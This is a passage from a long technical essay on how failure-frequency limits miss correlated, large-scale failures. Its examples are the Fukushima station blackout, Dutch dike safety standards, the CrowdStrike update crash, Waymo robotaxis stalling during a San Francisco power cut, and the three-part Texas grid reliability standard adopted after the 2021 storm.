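Japan's guidelines required plants to withstand only a short blackout, which in practice meant 30 minutes or less. The commentary on the guidelines said that designers need not consider a prolonged blackout, because operators could expect to restore the transmission lines or the emergency generators.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut every grid connection to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three of the six reactors were operating. Those three shut down and the emergency generators started as intended. About fifty minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site, which the operator, TEPCO, had protected against about 6 metres. Only one of the plant's thirteen emergency generators continued to supply power, an air-cooled machine at Unit 6 that also kept Unit 5 safe. Two other air-cooled generators survived the flood but could not supply power because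 the water had disabled their switchgear.

The three reactors that had been operating lost their cooling at different times:

- At Unit 1 the flood also disabled the batteries. Cooling stopped almost immediately, and the core began to melt within hours.
- Unit 3 still had batteries, and its steam-driven pumps cooled the core until early on 13 March.
- At Unit 2 a steam-driven pump ran for nearly three days without battery control, far longer than anyone had planned for, and failed on 14 March.

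Grid power reached Units 1 and 2 at Fukushima Daiichi on 20 March 2011, nine days after the tsunami. By then the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 had melted. Workers had come close to reconnecting part of the supply on 12 March, but a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cables they had just laid for Unit 2. The accident itself therefore prolonged the blackout, and a fixed probability of restoring power cannot represent this effect.

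A single earthquake and the tsunami it caused pushed all three factors in the NRC's calculation close to one. Generators a hundred times as reliable would have made no difference if they had been in the same basements with the same switchgear. Longer-lasting batteries could have helped Unit 3, but not Unit 1, where the flood destroyed the battery supply before it could run down. The accident was mainly a common-cause failure. Although the blackout lasted over a week longer than the assumed 30 minutes, a longer coping duration alone would probably not have prevented the accident.

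### Rules without an end time

Regulators responded mainly with requirements about duration. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a loss of all alternating-current power that affects every reactor on a site and has no assumed end. Each plant begins with its installed equipment, then connects portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally receives heavier equipment from two national depots that the industry built. A 2019 rule made the requirement permanent. Plants must be able to maintain cooling with outside help "indefinitely", or until they no longer need the emergency measures, but the rule does not specify a probability of success.

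In 2013, Japan's new nuclear regulator began requiring that a plant's batteries last 24 hours and that the plant be able to manage for seven days with what it has on site. The regulator also adopted a numerical goal that a large release of radioactive caesium should occur less than once in a million reactor-years. This goal applies to the regulatory system as a whole, whereas each plant must meet the time requirements before it can operate.

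A duration is easier to check than a probability. An inspector can count batteries, measure a fuel tank and time a crew as it connects a pump, but estimates of the chance of a nine-day blackout depend on a handful of past events. The American requirement also removes the need to guess how long a blackout might last.

Even a plant whose pumps can run for months still has to guess how severe the cause of an event will be. The NRC's 2019 rule requires plants to protect their portable equipment against natural events as large as those assumed in the original design. After Fukushima, the NRC had told plants to reassess their earthquake and flood hazards, and at many sites the new estimates were higher. A draft of the rule would have required plants to use the new estimates, but the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement and left the reassessed hazards to reviews of individual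 plants. A plant can therefore comply with the rule even if a flood above the original estimate would disable its pumps on the first day.

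## Events that cover a large area or many units

The size of a fleet and the failure rate of its units determine the expected number of failures, but not whether they happen one at a time or all on the same day. Having more places that can break makes a failure somewhere more likely, and Dutch dikes are mainly an example of this effect. When the places share a cause of failure, as in fleets that run the same software, events are rarer but larger.

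### A thousand units at the same limit

Suppose a water company runs 1,000 pumping stations, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ a year. If the stations fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent, and ten or more failures in the same year are practically impossible. If instead all the stations depend on one control centre and fail only when it does, there is a 10⁻⁴ chance each year that all 1,000 fail, and otherwise none does.

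The middle column of the table describes a mixture, in which a tenth of each station's failures have a cause that stops them all.

| | Independent | One tenth shared | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability per station per year | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Expected failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 9.5% | 8.6% | 0.01% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | About 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |

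An inspector who checks only the first two rows cannot tell the three companies apart. Looking at past failures doesn't help much either, because the company that could lose all its stations at once will usually look safer. Over thirty years, that company has a 99.7 per cent chance of having no failures, compared with 5 per cent for the company with independent stations.

If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the expected harm is the same in all three cases. Often it isn't proportional, because repair crews, spare parts and neighbouring stations can cope with a few failures but not with a thousand. Suppose the company has ten crews, and each can repair one station a day. In 10,000 years, the independent stations have about 1,000 failures, nearly all repaired within a day, for a total of 1,000 station-days without service. The dependent stations have one event in that time, in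 which all 1,000 fail together. The crews need 100 days to repair them all, so the outages last much longer and total about 50,000 station-days. The failure rate per station is the same, but the expected loss of service is fifty times greater.

Shared causes of failure can also be an advantage when every unit must work. If the company needed all 1,000 stations, the system would fail in 9.5 per cent of years with independent stations but in only 0.01 per cent with dependent ones. A row of dikes is such a system, because a single gap lets the water through. With backups, shared causes have the opposite effect and make system failure more likely.

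### The length effect

Dutch law divides the country's main flood defences into 234 segments averaging 15 kilometres in length. A breach anywhere along a segment has roughly the same consequences. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), a long stretch of dike is more likely to fail somewhere than at any one point, which engineers call the length effect.

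The effect of a dike's length on its failure probability depends on what makes it fail. Extra length adds little risk of overtopping, because the water level outside is nearly the same for many kilometres, and a uniform dike that is too low at one point is probably too low everywhere. The soil underneath can change within a few hundred metres, so every additional stretch is another chance to meet a weak spot, such as an old river bed full of sand. According to *Safety Standards of Flood Defenses* (Vrijling, Schweckendiek and Kanning, 2011), a whole dike is about 2 to 10 times as likely as one cross-section to fail by overtopping, and for failures that depend on the soil the ratio can be around 100.

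The most important soil-related failure is piping, in which water seeps under the dike, carries sand away and gradually hollows out a channel. For piping, Dutch engineers calculate the ratio N as

N = 1 + aL ÷ b

where L is the length of the segment, a is the fraction of it that is sensitive to piping, and b is the length of a stretch that behaves independently of its neighbours. Teixeira, Wojciechowska and ter Horst (2016), in *Derivation of the semi-probabilistic safety assessment for piping*, recommend a = 1 and b = 350 metres. A 20-kilometre segment then has an N of about 58, so each cross-section has to be about 58 times as reliable as the segment.

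The limit for one cross-section gets stricter still, because piping may use up only part of the permitted flooding probability. In the 2017 rules its standard share was 24 per cent. If the segment may flood once in 10,000 years, the calculation is

10⁻⁴ × 0.24 ÷ 58 = 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year

or about once in 2.4 million years for piping at one cross-section.

The values of a and b are not well established. An earlier guideline set b at 300 metres and a at 0.9 along the upper rivers and 0.4 elsewhere, which gives an N of 61 or 28 for the same 20 kilometres. Teixeira and colleagues tried to check the parameters with two methods of calculation for whole segments, but neither gave a conclusive result. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection notes that changing a failure mechanism's share of the permitted probability by a factor of two makes a barely perceptible difference to the size of a dike.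 A factor of two in N changes the requirement by the same amount, so it should also have little effect on the dike's size.

How the limit is divided among failure mechanisms can matter more. In an example by Vrijling and colleagues, piping gets only 3 per cent of a system limit of one failure in 1,000 years, and N is 100. The limit for a cross-section is therefore one in 3.3 million years. With the 2017 share and an N of 58, the same system limit gives a cross-section limit of about one in 240,000 years, fourteen times less strict.

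How often a cross-section may fail also depends on where officials draw the segment boundaries. If they split a 20-kilometre segment in two and give each half the original limit, N falls to about 30, and each cross-section may fail almost twice as often. The aviation rules have the same weakness when an analyst splits one failure condition into two. To address this problem, the Dutch give shorter segments a stricter limit and make segments roughly equal in length.

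### From a water level to a probability of flooding

Before 1953, the Dutch built dikes to the highest water level on record plus half a metre. In February of that year a North Sea storm broke the dikes in more than 150 places and killed 1,836 people. The government's Delta Commission then introduced design water levels, which dikes had to withstand safely. In the west of the country, the design level was set so that the sea would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it each year. Less vulnerable areas were allowed a higher chance, up to 1 in 250 in some.

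A design water level specifies the load on a dike, but not how likely the dike is to fail under that load or a smaller one. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, some floodwalls in New Orleans slid away or failed by piping while the water was still below their tops and below design conditions, as Vrijling and colleagues describe.

Since January 2017, Dutch law has therefore limited the probability of flooding, whatever the cause. Each segment has its own maximum, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Flooding here means that the defence fails and causes deaths or substantial economic damage. In practice, engineers use an average depth of 20 centimetres in a postcode area as the threshold.

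The old and new figures are hard to compare because the old standard set a design water level, while the new limits cover every type of failure along a whole segment. The coast of South Holland used to have a design water level of 1 in 10,000, and its segments now have flooding limits between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 30,000. Some of the new limits are numerically more lenient, but the Expertise Network for Flood Protection considers them stricter in practice for almost all segments.

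Three criteria determine the limits. The first protects the individual. Nobody behind the dikes should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood, where

individual risk = probability of flooding × mortality × (1 − fraction evacuated)

Mortality is the chance that someone who is still in the area dies. It is about 1 per cent in most historical floods, but can reach 10 per cent in a small, deep polder that fills quickly. Without evacuation, the limit is one flood in 1,000 years where mortality is 1 per cent, and one in 10,000 years where it is 10 per cent. If 90 per cent of people can leave in time, both limits allow floods ten times as often. This criterion sets the standard for about a third of the segments.

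The second criterion is economic. A higher dike costs more but floods less often, and the best height is the one with the lowest total of building costs and expected damage. In its simplest form, which the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out after the 1953 flood, the optimal probability of flooding is

P = I × B × r ÷ D

Here I is the cost of raising the dike by one metre, r is the interest rate, D is the damage from a flood, and B is the increase in height, in metres, that makes overflow about 2.7 times less likely. If raising the dike costs €100 million per metre, B is 0.33 metres, r is 5.5 per cent and D is €10 billion, the optimal flood frequency is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or about once in 5,500 years. If the damage is twice as large, the optimum is once in 11,000 years. The expected damage is €1.8 million a year in both cases, because the permitted frequency halves when the damage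 doubles. The calculations for 2017 also allowed for economic growth and rising water, and counted €6.7 million for each death.

The third criterion concerns the number of people who die in one event. Engineers added up the risks for the whole country because one disaster can affect several segments. With all defences at the new standard, the probability of a flood that kills 10,000 people or more is about 1 in 100,000 a year, which the experts judged low enough. Six segments in the southwest still received stricter limits because a flood there could kill so many people.

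Unlike a uniform failure rate, these criteria together take the extent of a flood into account. However, extent matters only when the government sets the limit, and the limit is still a frequency. As a result, Den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok (2025) point out in *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences*, measures that make a flood less damaging do not help dike managers comply, so managers tend to leave them out of their plans even when they would be worth the money.

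A limit per segment also doesn't determine how often there will be a flood somewhere in the country. If all 234 segments failed independently at a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year, there would be a flood about once every five years. If one storm always broke all of them, floods would come about once every 1,000 years, but each would cover every protected area in the country. The actual frequency is somewhere between these two. The Expertise Network says only that the national probability is higher than that of the weakest segment.

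### Does ignoring correlation overstate the risk?

The same uncertainty arises within a segment when engineers combine the failure probabilities of its parts. The segment's failure probability is again at most the sum of these and at least the largest of them. The Dutch rules mostly give a value close to the sum. Vrijling and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the parts as independent, although the same high water loads them all, but defend it as a reasonable, conservative choice for a standard.

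Critics consider the calculated probabilities of flooding from soil-related failures too high to be realistic. *Length-Effects in Reliability Analysis of Internal Erosion in Earthen Dikes*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, starts from this criticism and finds that the assessment of single cross-sections is conservative. It also suggests ways to reduce the length effect.

The sum of the dike sections' failure probabilities overstates the risk by an amount that depends on how closely failure follows the water level. If ten sections each have a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, the sum is 5 × 10⁻³ a year.

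- In the first case, the sections fail only at a water level that occurs once in 1,000 years, and each then has a 50 per cent chance of breaching. At least one almost certainly does, so the probability of flooding is about 10⁻³ a year. The sum is five times too high.
- In the second case, the sections can fail at a level that occurs once in 20 years, but each has only a 1 per cent chance of breaching. The probability of flooding is 4.8 × 10⁻³ a year, and the sum is nearly right.

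Van den Brand (2024), in *Development of a probabilistic method for dike safety assessment*, applied this reasoning to two hypothetical sea dikes, each five kilometres long. His method first calculates the chance that the whole dike fails at each water level, treating the soil properties of different sections as independent. It then weights the results by how often each level occurs. The official Dutch method, in use since 2023, starts by calculating a yearly failure probability for each cross-section, so it doesn't account for the sections sharing the same water level.

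The recalculation gave a lower probability than the official method for piping and for all failure mechanisms combined. The combined probability was close to the lowest possible value, since the same high water tends to cause all the mechanisms. But the recalculation gave a higher probability for slope instability, where the inner side of the dike slides away. The official method assumes that only 3.3 per cent of the dike's length contributes to that risk, which van den Brand considers too optimistic, especially for a uniform dike. For overtopping, he recommends keeping the official method because his own underestimates how similar the conditions are along the dike.

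Ignoring correlation therefore overstates the total, at least for these two dikes, but other simplifications can understate part of it. The evidence is thin because it comes from one master's thesis with invented dikes, and the reduction depends on the number and strength of the sections.

A lower probability of flooding can come with larger floods. The expected number of breaches is 5 × 10⁻³ a year in both cases above, but they come about five at a time in the first case and nearly always singly in the second. Extra breaches within one segment matter less, because they let water into the same area. When breaches are correlated across many segments, floods are rarer but put more of the country under water on the same night, as in 1953.

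### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

Software fleets are close to the fully dependent end of the scale, because every copy has the same design faults. The largest example so far is the failure of CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, on 19 July 2024. Falcon runs in the core of the Windows operating system, and several times a day CrowdStrike sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent a file that crashed the computers that received it. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices had crashed by then.

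CrowdStrike's investigation traced the crash to a new type of detection rule that had 21 input values, when the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because none of the rules in use read the last value. On 19 July, one of the new rules made the program try to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

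The 3/T rule from the section on testing would have given a reassuring result the day before. If the affected computers had been running the faulty code for two months on average, they had accumulated about 12 billion device-hours without this failure. That gives an upper limit of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per device-hour, which is lower than the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure of an airliner. The calculation is invalid because all the devices had received the same rules, so they should be counted as one unit of exposure rather than millions.

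Recovery was slow for the same reason as in the pumping station example. Many computers crashed again each time they started, so they could not download a correction. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July and 99 per cent by 29 July. Hospitals postponed treatment, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

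Under a per-device limit, the event would have counted as one failure for each affected computer, which is not unusual for a Windows machine over a year. Microsoft estimated that it affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Averaged over all of them for a year, the event adds at most about 10⁻⁶ failures per device-hour. Unrelated crashes at a rate of 23,000 a day for a year would produce the same average, but help desks around the world would have handled them as routine work.

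A limit on failures per update would have been more informative than a limit per computer. With several updates a day, one update in a year that disables the computers receiving it gives a failure rate of roughly one in a thousand, which is very poor when a single update can reach the whole fleet. Such an event stands out only when the failure rate is measured per unit of the shared cause, in this case the file rather than the computer.

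### Robotaxis in a power cut

The cars in a driverless fleet share software, a city, a mobile network and the staff who help them remotely. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's taxis stopped. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped before a junction with their hazard lights on, and others that stopped in the middle of one, so that drivers had to swerve around them.

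The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a human a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo says the power cut caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog and delayed the answers.

At a hearing in San Francisco, Waymo said that about 70 people are available at any time to help its cars everywhere. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Either too few helpers or a lost connection could leave a car waiting, and both may have happened.

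A rough calculation shows why a team large enough for ordinary days can fail so suddenly. At the time, Waymo had more than 2,500 cars. More than 800 of them were in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The other figures here are invented. Suppose that each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. The 2,500 cars then send about 42 requests a minute, and the 70 staff can answer 70. If the cars ask independently, more than 70 requests arrive in the same minute only about once a month.

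Suppose 600 of the cars drive into a blackout and each sends a request every five minutes. With immediate answers, they alone would send 120 requests a minute. The team can't keep up, so the queue grows until each car waits about eight minutes, and nearly two-thirds of the cars in the blackout are stopped at any moment. No car or employee has become less reliable, but the team was big enough only while the requests were independent.

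A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

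The result under a per-mile limit depends on which events count as failures. A car that waits at a junction with its hazard lights on normally adds no crashes to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, and it adds no miles. CBS News cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. If the limit included stoppages, these would amount to one per 4.3 million miles over the 271 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. The rate would be the same if the 63 stops had happened in different months and cities. The rate per dark traffic light looks much worse, at about one reported stop for every 110 successful crossings.

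Neither figure includes the delay to the fire engine. Other traffic can drive around one stopped taxi, but dozens of them during an emergency can block the routes that rescuers need. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of cars stopping during an earthquake, flood or fire. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure.

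More staff would shorten the queue but would not help a car without a signal. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued after the hearing that the cars could have pulled over by themselves, and he blamed regulators for requiring a constant connection. His proposal would remove the cars' shared dependence on that connection, but they would then have to act without confirmation from staff in situations that now trigger a request for it.

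Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation checks in the early days of its service. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company planned to update all its cars to handle power cuts better. The update gives the cars information about an outage in the area so that they can proceed more decisively. This makes a similar stoppage less likely, but any mistake in the update would also reach every car.

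The next large stoppage, around the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, had a different shared cause. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that heavy traffic in San Francisco held up a number of Waymo's cars for so long that their batteries ran out. The dead cars then blocked traffic for hours.

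## Limiting the duration and size of failures as well as their frequency

Electricity planners in North America usually limit how often demand may exceed supply, but not how long a shortage may last or how many people may lose power. The most common limit is one day in ten years. After a winter storm in February 2021 left Texas short of electricity for about three days, the state added separate limits on duration and size.

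### One day in ten years

A power system has to match supply and demand at every moment, so when power stations cannot meet demand, operators disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the system running. To estimate how often this will happen, planners simulate a future year thousands of times, with different weather and breakdowns, and count the days with a shortage. The average number of such days per year is the loss-of-load expectation. Across much of North America, planners keep it at or below 0.1 days per year, or one day in ten years.

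This limit counts a shortage of 15 minutes as a whole day, so it does not allow 24 hours of blackout per decade, though people often read it that way. It is also an average over simulated years, so a particular decade can have more days with shortages, or none. If those days are independent, a grid exactly at the limit has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in ten years and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The limit does not cover power cuts from fallen lines, which cause most of the outages that customers notice.

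Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* that a limit of 2.4 hours of shortage a year is weaker than a limit of 0.1 days a year, even though 0.1 days is 2.4 hours. If each shortage lasts three hours, a grid with 2.4 hours of shortage a year has 0.8 shortages a year, eight times as many as the limit in days would allow. The two limits are equivalent only if every shortage lasts all day, so there is no general way to convert one into the other.

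European countries such as Britain, France and Belgium set their limits in hours, each allowing an average of three hours of shortage a year, according to *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (Stenclik, 2024), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a US non-profit organisation of electricity specialists. If each shortage lasted three hours, that would allow one a year instead of one a decade.

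Nobody seems to know exactly where the North American figure came from. Stenclik traces discussion of it to the 1940s and to Giuseppe Calabrese, an engineer at the New York utility Consolidated Edison. Calabrese considered one day in about 50 years satisfactory if operators first lowered the voltage to reduce demand, which corresponded to one day in 5.6 years without that measure. He said each utility should choose its own value to suit local conditions. Most ended up with the same value, partly because customers rarely complained about it.

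### Two grids with the same number of shortages

Suppose that two grids each have a shortage once in ten years on average. The first is short of 1 gigawatt (GW) for one hour, roughly the output of one large power station. The second is short of 20 GW for 70 hours. To compare them, a planner can calculate the expected unserved energy, which is the average amount of electricity per year that customers want but cannot get:

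expected unserved energy = frequency × average shortfall in power × duration

added up over all types of shortage. This is the formula for expected harm, with missing electricity as the measure of harm.

| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Shortages per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days with a shortage per year | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Hours of shortage per year | 0.1 | 7 |
| Expected unserved energy per year | 0.1 GWh | 140 GWh |

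The two grids have the same number of shortages. Counting days shows only a small part of the difference between them, because 70 hours span three or four calendar days, and counting hours shows a factor of 70. Only unserved energy also includes the size of the shortage, and by that measure the second grid is 1,400 times worse.

Even a factor of 1,400 probably understates the difference in harm, because expected unserved energy gives the seventieth hour of an outage the same weight as the first. A house without heating for an hour stays warm, but after three days without heating in freezing weather, its pipes may burst and the people inside may die of cold.

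### Texas in February 2021

The second grid resembles Texas during the storm. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 per cent of the state's electricity demand. Early on 15 February 2021 it began to order power cuts, which reached about 20 GW at their peak. Stenclik, in *Beyond 1-day-in-10-Years*, compares them with the rolling blackouts in California six months earlier:

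| | California, August 2020 | Texas, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a shortage | 2 | 3 |
| Hours of shortage | 6 | 71 |
| Unserved energy | 2,700 MWh | 990,000 MWh |

The Texas figures imply an average cut of about 14 GW. The Texas event affected one and a half times as many days as California's, but customers went without 367 times as much electricity.

More than four million Texans lost power, according to FOX 7 Austin's *ERCOT ranked D- for Texas power grid planning* (2026). The state health department eventually attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them to hypothermia. The power cuts did not cause all of these deaths, since the count includes deaths in road accidents.

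The cold raised demand for heating and reduced supply by freezing equipment at power stations and gas wells. Some of the power cuts then stopped gas facilities that ran on electricity, which left gas-fired power stations with even less fuel. The Texas grid has few connections to the rest of the country, so it could import little power.

Texas was without more than 30 GW of generating capacity for over two days. A calculation that assumed independent breakdowns would have made such an event look impossible. If 300 power stations of 250 MW each are out of order 10 per cent of the time, an average of 30 are out at once, with a standard deviation of about five. Losing 30 GW would require 120 to be out together, more than 17 standard deviations above the average.

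### Why a frequency limit used to be enough

For decades, the loss-of-load expectation worked fairly well as a substitute for unserved energy. Most simulated shortages began when several power stations happened to break down on a day of high demand and ended when demand fell in the evening. As Stenclik explains, planners who knew how many shortages to expect could therefore estimate how much electricity would be missing.

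Batteries weaken this relationship because they can cover a shortage of a few hours but run down in a longer one. Suppose a grid has nine two-hour shortages and one 30-hour shortage per century. It meets the limit, with an average of 0.48 hours of shortage a year. If batteries eliminate the short ones, the grid has only a tenth of the shortages the limit allows. Its owners can then close power stations until there are ten shortages per century again. If these all last 30 hours, the grid still meets the limit, but the average is 3 hours a year, more than six times the original average.

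Wind and solar power add another shared cause, because one spell of calm, dark weather reduces their output over a large area. Stenclik also objects that planners treat the limit as the dividing line between adequate and inadequate grids, although every improvement in reliability costs money. Most regions have never compared that cost with the damage caused by a shortage.

### What the ESIG report recommends

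The report recommends keeping the frequency limit and using expected unserved energy alongside it. That measure is still an average, so the report also recommends looking separately at the worst simulated years. A planner can limit a percentile, such as the 97.5th, which only one simulated year in 40 exceeds. A planner can also average over the worst years, which gives a measure called conditional value at risk.

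These two measures can give very different results. If the second grid's 1,400 GWh shortage happened once in 100 years and there were no others, the 97.5th percentile of unserved energy would be zero, because 99 per cent of years would have no shortage. The average over the worst 2.5 per cent of years would be 560 GWh. A percentile does not reflect how large the shortages beyond it are, or whether there are any.

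Stenclik recommends stress tests for events too rare to have a credible probability. The planner specifies an event, such as a cold snap with limited gas supplies, and runs a simulation to check whether the grid could withstand it. Tri-State, a power supplier based in Colorado, first tests its plans against the one-day-in-ten-years standard and then against separate limits on hours of shortage and unserved energy in extreme weather.

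A limit on duration alone would give operators too much freedom to shorten a failure by making it larger. In one of the report's examples, a grid is 14 MWh short even after using all its stored energy. Depending on when operators discharge the batteries, the same 14 MWh shortage can last four hours with a peak of 4 MW or eight hours with a peak of 2 MW. A five-hour limit alone would force operators to choose the shorter shortage with the higher peak, even if utilities could manage the longer one more safely.

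ESIG informally polled more than 175 specialists, and about three-quarters wanted a new standard with several measures. Many of those polled belonged to groups that work on this question, including the report's own task force, so the poll is weak evidence of industry opinion.

### The three parts of the Texas rule

According to The Daily Texan's *Public Utility Commission adopts reliability standards for ERCOT power grid* (2024), Texas lawmakers responded to the storm with Senate Bill 3, which introduced measures to protect power equipment against the weather. The law also required the state's utility regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, to define how reliable the grid should be, and the commission approved a standard in August 2024. Its *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* has three criteria, and the grid must meet all three in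 simulation.

**Frequency.** Shortages may occur at most once in ten years on average. The rule's term for this limit is "loss-of-load expectation", but it counts events instead of days. The 2021 storm would count as one event, but as three days under the traditional method. This criterion is therefore more lenient than the traditional one for multi-day shortages. A shortage begins slightly before supply runs out, because ERCOT has to keep 1,500 MW in reserve to hold the system stable.

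**Duration.** A shortage must last less than 12 hours, with an "exceedance tolerance" of 1 per cent.

**Size.** In the worst hour of a shortage, the cut must be smaller than the amount that utilities can safely rotate among customers, again with a tolerance of 1 per cent. ERCOT must calculate this amount every year with the companies that operate the transmission lines.

To rotate outages, utilities switch off one group of neighbourhoods for a while, reconnect them and switch off the next. They can rotate only some of their circuits, because others supply hospitals or serve as an automatic defence against a collapse of the whole grid. Suppose the circuits available for rotation have a total demand of 28 GW. If operators have to cut 7 GW, each neighbourhood on these circuits is without power for a quarter of the time, perhaps one hour in four. If they have to cut 14 GW, each is without power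 half the time, and at 28 GW every available circuit stays off until the shortage ends.

The size limit therefore also affects how long each household is without power. If the cut is small, each home might lose electricity for three separate hours during a 12-hour shortage. In 2021 the cuts were so large that utilities could not rotate them properly, and some homes had no power for days while others never lost it.

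### What the one per cent means

The rule defines the exceedance tolerance as a percentage of simulations, each of which is one possible version of the year under study. A tolerance of 1 per cent therefore means that at most one simulated year in a hundred may contain a shortage of 12 hours or more. *Triple Metrics for Resource Adequacy*, a presentation by ERCOT's director of resource adequacy (Warnken, 2024), likewise equates 1 per cent with once in 100 years.

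With one shortage per decade, the definition allows one shortage in ten to last 12 hours or more. A reader could easily mistake the limit for 1 per cent of shortages, which would allow one that long only every 1,000 years.

Other descriptions leave out the tolerance. In a public summary, ERCOT (2026) describes the limits as maximums across all simulated outcomes. If that were literally true, a single 12-hour shortage in 10,000 simulations would make the grid fail the standard.

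With the tolerance included, the limits on duration and size are themselves limits on frequency, each for a worse class of event:

| Class of event | Highest permitted frequency |
|---|---|
| Any shortage | Once in 10 years |
| A shortage of 12 hours or more | Once in 100 years |
| A shortage too large to rotate safely | Once in 100 years |

The structure is similar to that of the severity classes in aviation, but the permitted frequency falls by a factor of ten between classes instead of a hundred. An event that is both long and large counts towards both stricter limits.

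The first of the two imaginary grids easily meets the Texas standard. The second has a shortage in one year out of ten. Its shortages always last far longer than 12 hours and are too large to manage with rotating outages, so the grid exceeds both tolerances tenfold. To comply, its owners must make such events ten times rarer, or shorten and shrink most of them. If they only make them rarer, the grid passes with 14 GWh of expected unserved energy a year, still 140 times as much as the first grid has.

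This is possible because the worst classes have no upper limit. A shortage of 13 hours and one of 71 hours have the same permitted frequency, so a grid that suffered a repeat of February 2021 once a century could be compliant. The commission could have restricted this by capping expected unserved energy, but the rule only requires ERCOT to report that figure. Warnken explains that the figure is also an average, so it does not show how long or large the extreme events are. He is right, since 140 GWh a year could also come from 140 one-hour shortages of 1 GW. That is a reason not to use unserved energy alone, but the standard already has three parts, so it is a weak reason to leave it out.

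Belgium limits electricity shortages to an average of three hours a year and allows more than 20 hours in at most one year out of 20. In the US, the Northwest Power and Conservation Council developed a four-part standard that limits the frequency of shortages and the 97.5th percentile of their duration, peak size and yearly energy. Texas also considered using the 97.5th percentile and limiting energy, but it settled on limits that may be exceeded in one year in 100 and dropped the energy limit.

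### Whether the limits are worth their cost

The same frequency limit can be too expensive for one grid and too lenient for another. In August 2024 the commission also set a value of lost load, an estimate of what each megawatt-hour not delivered costs customers, at $35,000. The American Public Power Association reports that the figure came from a consumer survey and an analysis by ERCOT.

One extra megawatt of generating capacity saves one megawatt-hour in each hour of shortage, provided that it works. Suppose it costs $140,000 a year. It then pays for itself if there are more than four hours of shortage a year:

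$140,000 ÷ $35,000 per hour = 4 hours

The first imaginary grid has 0.1 hours of shortage a year, so the extra megawatt would save $3,500 a year, a fortieth of its cost. The second grid has seven hours a year, so the extra megawatt would save $245,000 a year, more than it costs. Although both grids have one shortage per decade, the first has far too much capacity and the second has too little.

This favours a standard that takes duration into account, but it doesn't show that more power stations are the remedy. If the new plant has less than a 57 per cent chance of working during the storm, it is not worth building on the second grid either. Insulating the existing plants and securing their gas supply may save more for the same money. Using a single value of lost load is also a simplification, because losing a megawatt-hour on the third day of a freeze probably matters more than losing one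 in the first hour.

The commission answered concerns about cost by noting that failing the standard has no automatic consequence. If the grid fails the standard, ERCOT has to propose changes to the electricity market and estimate what each would cost. An independent monitor reviews the proposals, the public can comment, and the commission decides whether any change is necessary. Texans therefore can't be made to pay for a very expensive improvement solely because of a simulation result. This also makes the standard much weaker than an aviation limit, since the commission may decide to do nothing.

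The choice of 12 hours can still be criticized as arbitrary. Warnken presents the size limit as a physical constraint, but describes the duration limit as a policy decision about the longest outage customers should have to accept. The 1 per cent tolerances are also judgements, but they improve on the old rule of one day in ten years because the commission set them in a public procedure and knows which event it wanted to make rarer.

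### How assumptions decide the result

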